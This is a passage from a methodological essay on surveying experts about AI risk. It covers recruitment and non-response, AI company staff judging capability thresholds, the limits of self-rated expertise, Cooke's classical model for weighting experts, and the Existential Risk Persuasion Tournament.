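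*AI Alternative Futures* also had a worksheet version. It asked respondents to save a completed copy in a shared online folder, under any title they liked, without overwriting other people's copies. Respondents could presumably see one another's files. That may not bother people who regularly post on forums, but a serving intelligence officer seems very unlikely to upload her views on an AI arms race to a folder that strangers can open.

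The team received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, the topic for which it most needed security analysts. Kilian and colleagues suggest that many experts found the impact questions less intuitive, and that such questions come more naturally to people in government, policy and long-range risk analysis. If so, the sample may have included few of those people. But Kilian had also offered a short form that asked only about likelihood, so the gap may instead be due to people with little time choosing that form.

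The paper lists DeepMind and OpenAI among the respondents' organisations but does not report how many people came from either company, how many worked in defence or intelligence, how many were invited, or how many came through the forums. It also does not report whether the 42 people who rated impact were among the 79 who rated likelihood. The scenarios combine the two ratings, so if different people supplied them, a scenario that looks "unlikely but very harmful" may be one that forum readers thought unlikely and policy analysts thought harmful.

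In a reply to a commenter on *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous", said it was his first, and joked that he was getting a doctorate in how not to do surveys. He had received a lot of feedback but had little time to act on it, because the project lasted only about six months. The post itself described the impact questions as vague and hard to judge. One online form defined "very unlikely" as 5–20% near the top and as 0–10% further down. The number of questions also varied, and the Effective Altruism Forum appeal described 13 dimensions and 43 conditions.

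An early form, *Scenario Mapping*, promised "a second iteration with domain experts" to refine the results. The published account of participation describes no second round, but the abstract describes the data as coming from domain experts. "A mixture of experts and interested readers" would be a fairer description, and the paper seems to acknowledge this when it discusses "enthusiasts" and people new to the field.

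This way of recruiting is tolerable for drawing up scenarios. A forum reader can think of a possibility that a general has missed, and nobody needs to know the response rate to judge whether it is worth considering. But nobody should cite the average ratings as the view of the defence community or of AI companies. A better version of the survey would have recruited each sector separately, with a target number for each, and published the counts.

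### Companies that survey their own staff

AI companies can survey their own employees without worrying about clearance or confidentiality. Recent system cards, the reports in which companies describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, include such surveys. The companies use the results as evidence on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. One such threshold might be the ability to do a junior AI researcher's job.

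This is a more sensible question for company staff than the probability of extinction. They are judging a tool they use every day, on work they do themselves, so they have what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise. They also get quick feedback, because an engineer who trusts the model with a task it can't do will soon find out.

The number of people asked matters, and so does how the company picked them. Suppose 20 employees try a model and all say it could not replace a junior researcher. If the company drew them at random from a large workforce, as many as 14% of all staff could still disagree, because a sample of 20 would miss a group that size about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). This limit would not hold if the company chose people from one team or whoever was free that week.

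Counting votes may also be the wrong way to use the answers to a survey about capability. A model has an ability if anyone can get it to show that ability, so one engineer who has found a way to make it do a junior researcher's job outweighs 19 who haven't. A lone dissenter is therefore worth a follow-up interview, even though she would be only a small minority in a survey of opinion.

Employees have a conflict of interest when they judge whether their company's model has crossed a risk threshold. If they say it has, the company may have to delay the launch or pay for new safeguards. Employees who own shares would lose money from a delay, and they may not want to hold up their colleagues' work. The bias can also go the other way, because people who have spent a year building a model may overrate its abilities. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

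Follow-up interviews can add a subtler bias. If a manager asks only the employees who said "yes" whether they understood the question, some will change their answer, quite possibly for good reasons. Employees who said "no" because they misunderstood never get that chance, so even honest corrections can only lower the number of "yes" answers. A company could avoid this by interviewing a random sample of employees from both groups.

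An outside organisation could run the whole survey. The company would supply a list of everyone who had used the model extensively, and the organisation would choose whom to ask, keep the individual answers to itself, and publish the question wording and totals. This would remove the pressure from managers, but employees who own shares would still have a financial interest in the company.

Some employees make their concerns public themselves, as individual staff of AI companies did in September 2026. Such warnings are not a representative sample of opinion inside the companies. If a company has 3,000 employees, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of going public with a warning in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 95%. An outsider who sees one warning therefore learns very little about how many of the other 2,999 agree. Several warnings are stronger evidence,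 especially if they come from people in different teams who have not coordinated. Silence from the rest is weak evidence of either agreement or disagreement, because the contracts and loyalties that keep people out of surveys also keep them from speaking to journalists.

Testimony from former employees is most useful when it describes what they saw. If a former employee says that a company skipped a safety test, a regulator can ask for the records and question other people who were there. A regulator can't check her estimate that the chance of extinction is 20% in this way, and it deserves about as much weight as any other well-informed person's. If she gave up money or a career to speak, she is probably sincere, but she could still be wrong about the probability. Researchers can also use public warnings to choose survey questions. If a warning describes a new way for things to go wrong,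 the next survey could ask other employees privately whether they have seen the same thing.

### Officers answering a questionnaire

There is some direct evidence on how well defence and intelligence staff judge probabilities. None of it concerns AI catastrophe, but it is relevant to how a researcher should use such people.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries. They made 63,130 judgements about statements on military, economic and political affairs. For one question, they estimated the chances that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

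Friedman recruited through NATO's defence college, the US National War College, and one military school each in Canada and Norway, all of which give advanced training to officers and officials. In most groups, more than 90% of people took part. The institutions checked the questions in advance and made the survey part of their core courses, and each participant got a personal report on their biases in return. This dealt with most of the obstacles, because the employer had already given permission, nobody needed classified information, and busy people received something they wanted. With 90% participation, the worst-case range for non-response is 10 percentage points, compared with 85 for the 2023 survey of AI authors. A researcher could ask the same classes about AI, but the answers would reflect the views of officials who attend staff colleges, not those of AI specialists.

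The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they thought had a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and when they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. They had some knowledge, since the statements they gave higher probabilities were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. A group of 775 people recruited to take one of the same surveys did about as badly, so the officials' careers do not seem to have made them better calibrated.

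Friedman also found a bias towards saying things are true. He randomly gave participants one of two opposite versions of a question, for example whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

Surveys of AI risk nearly always ask for the probability that something bad will happen, so a bias of this kind would push their estimates up. Researchers can easily check for it by asking half of the officials for the chance that an army will give an AI system control over a certain weapon by 2030, and the other half for the chance that it won't. If the two averages add up to more than 100%, the wording is affecting the answers.

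Training also takes little time. Friedman had a random subset of participants spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups, and they made significantly better judgements, almost entirely because they became more cautious. An AI risk survey could easily include a page like this. Friedman also advises officials to treat an outcome that seems unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%, but it would be dangerous to apply this to catastrophes, for example by raising a 2% estimate of extinction to 40%. The advice suits a questionnaire in which a large share of the statements are true. In the paired questions, exactly half of the possible versions were true, so moving an answer towards 50% usually helped.

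### Analysts writing a report

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. They checked 1,514 forecasts from the analysts' reports. One forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months.

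The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened even more often than they said. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, scored a further 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

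The two groups did very different work. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions on many subjects in one sitting, and he notes that he measured their intuitions. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they had studied for years, and a manager reviewed each forecast, often after the analyst had consulted colleagues and other officials. Mandel and Barnes call the result "an organizational product". They suspect that having to defend forecasts to sceptical readers made the analysts more careful. The analysts also chose what to forecast, whereas Friedman chose the questions for his officials. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither study shows how much each contributes.

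Intelligence analysts can also be overconfident. Friedman cites a study of 99 forecasts by US analysts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Friedman also cites a study of 199 US judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

Still, the comparison suggests that a researcher should recruit an analyst's office and not only the analyst. The five-minute forms that Kilian posted on LessWrong collect the sort of quick judgement that Friedman found unreliable. It would be more promising to send an intelligence unit three or four questions, give it a month, and ask for a forecast that a manager has challenged. The Canadian unit's practice also suggests a way to handle secrecy. Its analysts put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports and left them out of the finished ones, and Mandel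 and Barnes could later publish the scores, with examples edited to remove sensitive details. An agency could score its AI forecasts the same way and release only the results.

A reviewed forecast gives only one opinion, so it can hide disagreement among analysts. If three of fifteen analysts expect a disaster, researchers might learn this from separate answers, but not from one agreed number. An agency may also be unwilling to forecast that its own government will misuse AI. Researchers could ask for the analysts' individual estimates before the review as well as the final forecast.

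The Canadian record also covers only part of what an AI risk survey would ask. The forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, and the team left out conditional ones ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), which made up 15% of all the judgements in the reports. Many questions about AI risk are conditional, such as what a rival state would do if one country's army handed a weapon over to an AI system. The analysts may be good at these too, but their score on unconditional forecasts about the next six months is not evidence that they are.

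### Putting soldiers and AI researchers on one panel

A panel of company engineers, published AI researchers and defence analysts would have much of the knowledge that each group lacks, but its members would have to take one another seriously. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences and found that they placed little trust in militaries. The responses are more than five years old, and opinion may have shifted since.

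Low trust could affect a mixed panel in two ways. Some researchers may decline to join a project that a defence ministry sponsors or takes part in, which would leave a panel of AI researchers who are unusually comfortable with the military. Others may join but dismiss whatever the officers say. This would weaken the second round of a Delphi study, because the method depends on panellists changing their minds in response to good reasons. The finding from Zhang and colleagues does not prove that either would happen. A researcher who would never trust an army to use AI well may still readily believe an officer who says that the army takes years to buy equipment.

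Organisers can reduce the problem by keeping the panel anonymous and showing each argument without its author's employer. But the employer sometimes makes an argument credible. A claim that commanders routinely skip a test is more credible from someone who has watched them do it than from someone who has read about it. Organisers could attach a short description of relevant experience, such as "has worked in military procurement", and leave out the country and agency. If only one person on the panel fits the description, the organisers should ask her before using it.

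## What self-rated expertise measures

Self-rated expertise is a respondent's own statement of how much they know about a subject. Organisers often ask for it when they have no way to check what a panellist knows, and it takes only a line or two of a questionnaire. Researchers use the term for at least four different things.

An engineer who builds recommendation systems for an online shop might rate her expertise in AI at 8 out of 10. She has never come across the literature on how AI might cause a catastrophe, and has spent perhaps one afternoon thinking about the question. She is also 95% sure that the chance of extinction is below 1%. She would rank near the top of a panel on general self-rated expertise and confidence, but near the bottom on familiarity with the literature and time spent on the subject.

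A general self-rating of expertise is the easiest kind to collect. In Müller and Bostrom's survey about the future of AI, two such ratings averaged 5.85 and 6.26 out of 9. But general ratings are also the hardest to interpret, because respondents may compare themselves with different people. A doctoral student may choose 5 because she compares herself with her supervisor, while a journalist who knows much less may choose 7 because he compares himself with his readers.

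Questions about familiarity can define the points on the scale more concretely. Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers how well they knew AI safety, on a scale from "not familiar at all (first time hearing of the concept)" to "very familiar (worked on the topic)". About 3% chose the bottom answer and 15% the top one. But Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Somebody who had spent years making image classifiers more robust could honestly choose the top answer without having read anything about extinction.

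Time spent thinking about a subject mostly measures interest. AI Impacts compared respondents on this measure and found that those who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else.

Confidence is different because the same person can be sure of one answer and unsure of the next. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a study of whether research findings would hold up when repeated, participants rated their expertise and their understanding from 1 to 7 for each claim. The researchers also recorded how wide a range each person gave around their estimate. A narrow range can mean that someone knows the subject well, or that they don't know what they have overlooked. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared people's confidence when they were right with their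 confidence when they were wrong, in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts tended to know the limits of their knowledge better than non-experts did, but still made systematic mistakes about them.

Researchers use these answers to decide whom to admit, which questions to send to whom, how much weight each answer gets, and which subgroups to compare. Weighting is the riskiest of these uses. Suppose five people rate their expertise at 9 and put a risk at 20%, and five others rate theirs at 3 and put it at 5%. The plain average is 12.5%, but weighting by self-rating raises it to 16.25%. This is an improvement only if the first five really do know more. If they don't, the weights also waste information. The effective number of respondents is

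(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 60² ÷ 450 = 8

so the researcher has paid for ten answers and gets the precision of eight.

### Ratings and right answers

Researchers can test whether people who rate themselves highly are more accurate, at least on questions with known answers. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) did this in *Expert Status and Performance* with 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants worked in fields such as public health, biosecurity and weed ecology, and ranged from novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, each participant privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed the answers as a group, and answered again.

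People's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85 across all the workshops. The match was close even where most participants had never met and had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. Colleagues also gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. Replacing self-ratings with peer ratings may gain a researcher very little, because both seem to reflect what is on a person's CV.

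These ratings predicted accuracy poorly. After the discussion, the correlations between peer rating and error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the six workshops, and none was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues measured error as the distance between each person's answers and the truth, so a negative correlation means that highly rated people were more accurate.

Even so, highly rated experts were probably a little more accurate than the others. Five of the six correlations were negative, and their average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation in one workshop of 20 people was −0.441, just short of the roughly ±0.444 needed for significance in a group that size. In most of the workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was at least as good as that of its most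 highly regarded member, which is another reason not to give that person extra weight.

Burgman and colleagues published accuracy correlations only for peer ratings. Self-ratings presumably predicted accuracy about as badly, since the two kinds of rating were so similar, but the published figures don't establish this. Given a correlation of 0.85 between self-ratings and peer ratings, and −0.18 between peer ratings and error, the correlation between self-ratings and error could be anything from about −0.7 to 0.4.

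The questions also concerned established facts, in fields where people sometimes learn they were wrong. A researcher who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe gets no such corrections, so there is little reason to expect her self-rating to be a better guide.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

One reason self-ratings mislead is that people judge what they know partly by how expert they feel. In one experiment in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), 100 participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve terms were real, such as "home equity", and three were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, independently of how much they actually knew. The pattern was the same in biology,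 literature, philosophy and geography.

To test whether these people were only showing off, the researchers warned some participants that part of the list was fictitious. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that the warning made participants more cautious overall, but self-declared experts still overclaimed more than others. Fradera says this is probably because someone who knows the words "metabolic" and "toxin" gets a feeling of recognition from "meta-toxin" and mistakes it for a memory.

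The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes a further experiment, which tested whether feeling like an expert causes the overclaiming. Researchers randomly gave participants an easy quiz on American geography, a hard one, or none. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more geography afterward and were more likely to claim knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Opening a survey with simple questions about machine learning may therefore raise the self-ratings that come after them.

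The experiments were about people who felt like experts, although Fradera blamed experts in the title. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, the same team (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) later combined 17 studies and found that people who actually knew more about a subject were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms. This protection was modest, but it was strongest among people who thought highly of their own expertise. A high self-rating can thus come from someone who recognises the limits of their knowledge fairly well or from someone who doesn't, and a researcher can't tell which from the rating alone.

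This kind of mistake is easy to make in AI safety because the field's vocabulary is largely ordinary machine-learning words in new combinations. An engineer who works with rewards and training every day might well think she had seen a made-up term such as "convergent reward anchoring" before.

### Familiarity and concern

In a 2025 survey, Field asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how well they knew eight real terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. Each set ranged from widely known terms to specialised ones, and respondents rated their knowledge on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded.

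Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% knew the name at most, which leaves 16% who knew a little about it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true share is higher if any of the 63% knew the name.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew more about instrumental convergence than its name, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted something like the idea without being familiar with the term. And 41% of the sample had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, a standard topic in statistical machine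 learning, but that is not a good reason to call them incompetent.

Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. In the conclusion, Field nevertheless describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong.

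Much of the correlation could come from the seven safety researchers in Field's comparison of professions, who strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. Suppose they were seven of about 90 respondents and scored two points higher than the others on familiarity, on a 0-to-4 scale with a standard deviation of 1.3. Even if familiarity had no connection with concern among the others, those seven would produce a correlation of about −0.16 in the whole sample. Recalculating the correlation among academics only would be a useful check.

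Even if the link is real, people may have become worried by learning about the research, or they may have learned about it because they were already worried. Field leans towards the first explanation and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. A single survey can't show which came first, as the following example illustrates.

Say that a survey of 100 researchers finds that 24 of the 40 who know the literature are worried, compared with 18 of the 60 who don't. This could have come about in two ways:

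- **Reading changes minds.** At first, 30 of the 100 were worried. Then 40 people, 12 of them already worried, read the literature for reasons unrelated to their views. It convinced 12 more, so 24 of the 40 readers ended up worried.
- **Worried people read more.** From the start, 42 people were worried. Of these, 24 read the literature, as did 16 of the 58 who were not worried. Nobody changed their mind.

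The survey's results are identical in both cases, but teaching the literature to the other 60 would have very different effects. If reading changes minds, the number of worried researchers would rise from 42 to 60. If worry leads people to read, the number would stay at 42. A third factor, such as having friends who work on AI safety, may also lead people both to read and to worry.

Field's survey included a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the nine statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the differences were too small to show that any passage had an effect.

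This is weak evidence against the idea that learning raises concern. The passages took less than five minutes to read, far less time than it takes to learn a literature. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A stronger version would recruit several hundred researchers with no previous interest in the subject, pay a random half of them to take a course of about ten hours, and survey everyone again six months later. The course should include the best sceptical arguments, since otherwise the experiment would measure the effect of persuasion rather than knowledge.

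### Letting experts choose their questions

Many surveys about AI cover too many subjects for anyone to know them all. Organisers can use self-routing, in which people answer only in the domains where they say they have expertise. Saeri and colleagues did this in the MIT-led Delphi study. Self-routing spares a hardware security specialist from guessing about fairness and keeps such guesses out of the results.

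O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, took self-routing much further. They asked which kinds of technical research on AI reliability and security deserve more money, and divided the field into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each sub-area, and 53 took part. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any sub-area they didn't know well. They rated the rest from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the problem would greatly reduce severe harm from AI) and on tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). Multiplying the two averages gave each sub-area a "promise" score out of 25.

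With so many sub-areas, few people rated each one. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per sub-area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 sub-areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. The top-ranked sub-area, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, averaged a perfect 5 for importance from three people and 4.25 for tractability from four, for a score of 21.25. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, its score would have dropped to about 19.1, tying it for fourth place.

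A larger survey would fix this problem, but not the bias that comes from who does the rating. People who choose which fields to rate will mostly rate their own, which they usually consider important and promising. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents rated at least one sub-area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues call this broad optimism a strong signal for funders, but it may partly reflect respondents' views of their own fields. The survey was anonymous and the team could not match ratings to research interests, so they could not measure the bias.

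Some of the ratings suggest that respondents did more than promote their own work. Theoretical topics, such as why very large neural networks generalise well, ranked near the bottom, although the people who rated them had presumably claimed expertise in them. Respondents also rated access control for AI systems at 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, whereas someone who just wanted a grant would have rated both highly.

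Self-routing can distort comparisons between risks even if every group answers honestly, because some fields probably attract worried people more than others do. If specialists in biological weapons rate the risk they study ten percentage points higher than outsiders would, and specialists in misinformation rate theirs only two points higher, biological weapons may rank first only because of who chose to study them.

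Organisers could measure these gaps by asking each person to rate one randomly chosen domain in addition to their own. Suppose biologists put the biological risk at 20% and the cyber risk at 8%, while security engineers put them at 12% and 14%. Each group rates the risk in its own field higher than the other group does, by eight points for biology and six for cybersecurity. The organisers would still not know whether the biologists are too worried about biological weapons or know something that the engineers don't. But readers could see how much the ranking depends on who answered, which they couldn't see with self-routing alone.

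### Asking better questions

The simplest improvement is to ask people what they have done. Modest and boastful people will understand "Have you trained a language model in the past year?" in much the same way, and a researcher can check some of the answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* provides a little evidence that such facts can be useful. In this study, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed better calibrated than the 22 who had not. Age, employer, title, nationality, recruitment channel and past experience of advising on the reef made no clear difference. But the researchers compared seven characteristics on three measures of performance, so one apparent difference could easily have arisen by chance.

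Behavioural questions don't separate knowledge from worry, because worried people may also read more papers and attend more workshops. Surveys should therefore include questions about technical work as well as about reading on AI risk.

A short knowledge test is a better check, since it doesn't depend on what respondents say about themselves. A survey could describe four situations and ask which one illustrates instrumental convergence. It could also describe the idea without naming it, so that people who know the argument but not the jargon get credit. But good test questions are hard to write, and busy professors may resent being tested and quit the survey. Two or three questions per domain would be enough to show whether people who rate themselves high in that domain know more than people who rate themselves low, though too few to grade any individual reliably.

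Invented terms are quicker to answer, and a researcher can use them to correct the self-ratings. *Disease vocabulary size as a surrogate marker for physicians’ disease knowledge volume*, a study of how many diseases doctors know, describes a method that Meara and Buxton proposed for vocabulary tests. Let *h* be the share of real terms that a person claims to know, *g* the share of invented terms they claim to know, and *k* the share of real terms they truly know. If they claim unfamiliar real terms as often as invented ones, then

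h = k + (1 − k) × g, which gives k = (h − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Someone who claims to know 80% of the real terms and half of the invented ones gets a corrected score of 60%. A more careful person who claims to know 65% of the real terms and none of the invented ones scores 65%. But if the list has only three invented terms and she claims to know one of them, her score drops to 47.5%. The correction is therefore too crude for ranking individuals unless the list is long. It works better for comparing groups, such as when checking whether safety researchers overclaim more than other AI authors.

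Respondents can use a search engine to find out which terms are invented, so the disease study recommends giving the test on paper. Surveys of AI researchers usually run online, where respondents can have a language model check the list in seconds. AI researchers also coin new terms so quickly that an invented one may appear in a real paper before the survey closes.

Researchers can also report their results with and without people who rate their own expertise low, which needs no extra questions. They should choose the cut-off before they see the answers, or they could pick the one that gives the result they like. If leaving these people out barely changes the estimate, as with the AI Impacts respondents who had given the subject little thought, the definition of expertise matters little. If the estimate changes a lot, readers need to know why. In the example of the 100 researchers, dropping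 the 60 who don't know the literature raises the share of worried people from 42% to 60%. That would happen whether reading the literature had made people worried or worried people had read more of it, so researchers who published only the higher figure might just be reporting the views of people who were worried to begin with.

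## Testing expertise with questions that can be scored

People's ratings of their own expertise predict accuracy only weakly, so researchers need a test to decide whose probabilities to trust. They usually ask seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. For example, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used experts' judgments to estimate future food prices. A facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, and the experts who did best on these questions had the most influence on the final estimates.

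The study used the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. The model scores each expert on calibration and on how informative their answers are, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Researchers have also applied it to volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the effect of melting ice sheets on sea level.

### How the classical model scores an expert

For each seed question, an expert gives three estimates. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below her lowest estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These estimates divide the possible values into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, the true values should fall into the intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

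Imagine that two experts, Ruth and Omar, answer the same ten seed questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected out of ten | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% estimate | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Between the 5% and 50% estimates | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the 50% and 95% estimates | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Above the 95% estimate | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

Six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that Ruth had been 90% sure would contain them. To judge whether this was bad luck, the model uses a test statistic, which Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, writes in a form equivalent to

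T = 2 × N × (sum of s × ln(s / p))

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and *p* is the share that should have. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The results are

Ruth: 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) ≈ 15.0

Omar: 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111) ≈ 1.5

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The model uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives a score of about 0.002 for Ruth and 0.68 for Omar.

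An expert could do well on calibration alone by giving enormous ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each seed question, the researcher takes the smallest range that contains the true value and every expert's estimates, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is the average over all the seed questions of

sum of p × ln(p / r)

where *r* is the share of the whole range that an interval takes up. Say that the range always runs from 0 to 100, that Ruth always answers 40, 50 and 60, and that Omar always answers 25, 50 and 75. Ruth's information score is then 1.15 and Omar's is 0.37.

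Multiplying the two scores gives Ruth about 0.002 and Omar 0.25, so Omar gets 99% of the weight even though Ruth's answers are three times as informative. Ruth may get no weight, because the model excludes anybody whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The researcher scores the weighted average as if it were another expert and chooses the cut-off that gives it the best combined score.

Ruth and Omar gave the same middle estimate on every question, so their best guesses were equally good. Omar scores higher under the model only because he had a better idea of how wrong he might be.

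The weights are harder to justify when both experts are good. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, because the score is a p-value. Two such experts could easily score 0.9 and 0.1, and one would then get nine times the weight of the other by luck alone. More seed questions don't fix this, but they do expose bad experts more reliably. If Omar had answered 40 questions with the same proportions, his score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.11, because never being surprised by a high value is stronger evidence of poor calibration over 40 questions than over ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that extra seed questions also take up experts' time.

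Calleo lists two older criticisms, that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, people do best, on average, by stating what they really believe.

The scores reflect some real knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens at a technical training institution, where teachers did significantly better than students on both scores when the questions were technical. The same paper criticizes comparisons between Cooke's weights and a simple average. Cooke and Goossens judged the competing methods by the classical model's own scores, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. A fairer test would set the weights with half of the seed questions and judge them on the other half.

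### Seed questions with a common cause

The classical model assumes that the seed questions are independent. Calleo shows that if one common cause pushes many of the true values in the same direction, a well-calibrated expert can be surprised on all of them at once and get a very poor score, because the model counts one surprise many times. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although Calleo warns that conclusions about individual experts depend on how one models the dependence.

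A rough correction is to count the seed questions as a smaller number of independent ones. If Ruth's ten questions counted as five, her statistic would halve to 7.5 and her calibration score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06. She would still look overconfident, but her weight would be about 30 times as large.

Seed questions about AI are very likely to have this problem. For example, if ten questions ask about next year's scores on ten AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), one unexpectedly good model could beat expectations on nearly all of them, so the ten questions provide less evidence than they seem to. Calleo also finds that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even thousands of them are worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

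A researcher could mix benchmark questions with questions about chip sales, new laws and cyberattacks, which don't all depend on how good the next model is. But someone who predicts legislation well may be bad at predicting what a model will be able to do, so the researcher should score each subject separately.

None of this makes up for the lack of past AI catastrophes to use as seed questions. Questions about past food prices are a reasonable test of how well someone can forecast future food prices, because much the same forces affect both. For AI catastrophes, researchers can only score people on other topics and hope that the skill carries over.

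### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions and works with Philip Tetlock, held a tournament that asked experts and superforecasters about both the next few years and the rest of the century. The institute could score the short-term answers within a few years and then check whether the people who did well had different views on the long-term risks.

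*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", and told people to apply even if they were unsure whether they qualified. Participants had to spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks, for $2,000 to $10,000 depending on their engagement and accuracy. The organisers also wrote to existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter.

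Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements after a group discussion. The organisers chose 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate change. The other 89 participants were superforecasters.

Having analysts choose the experts was more careful than letting applicants certify themselves, but the analysts could choose only from people who had applied. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and time and have long worried about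 AI. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that experts willing to spend months on such a project are unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

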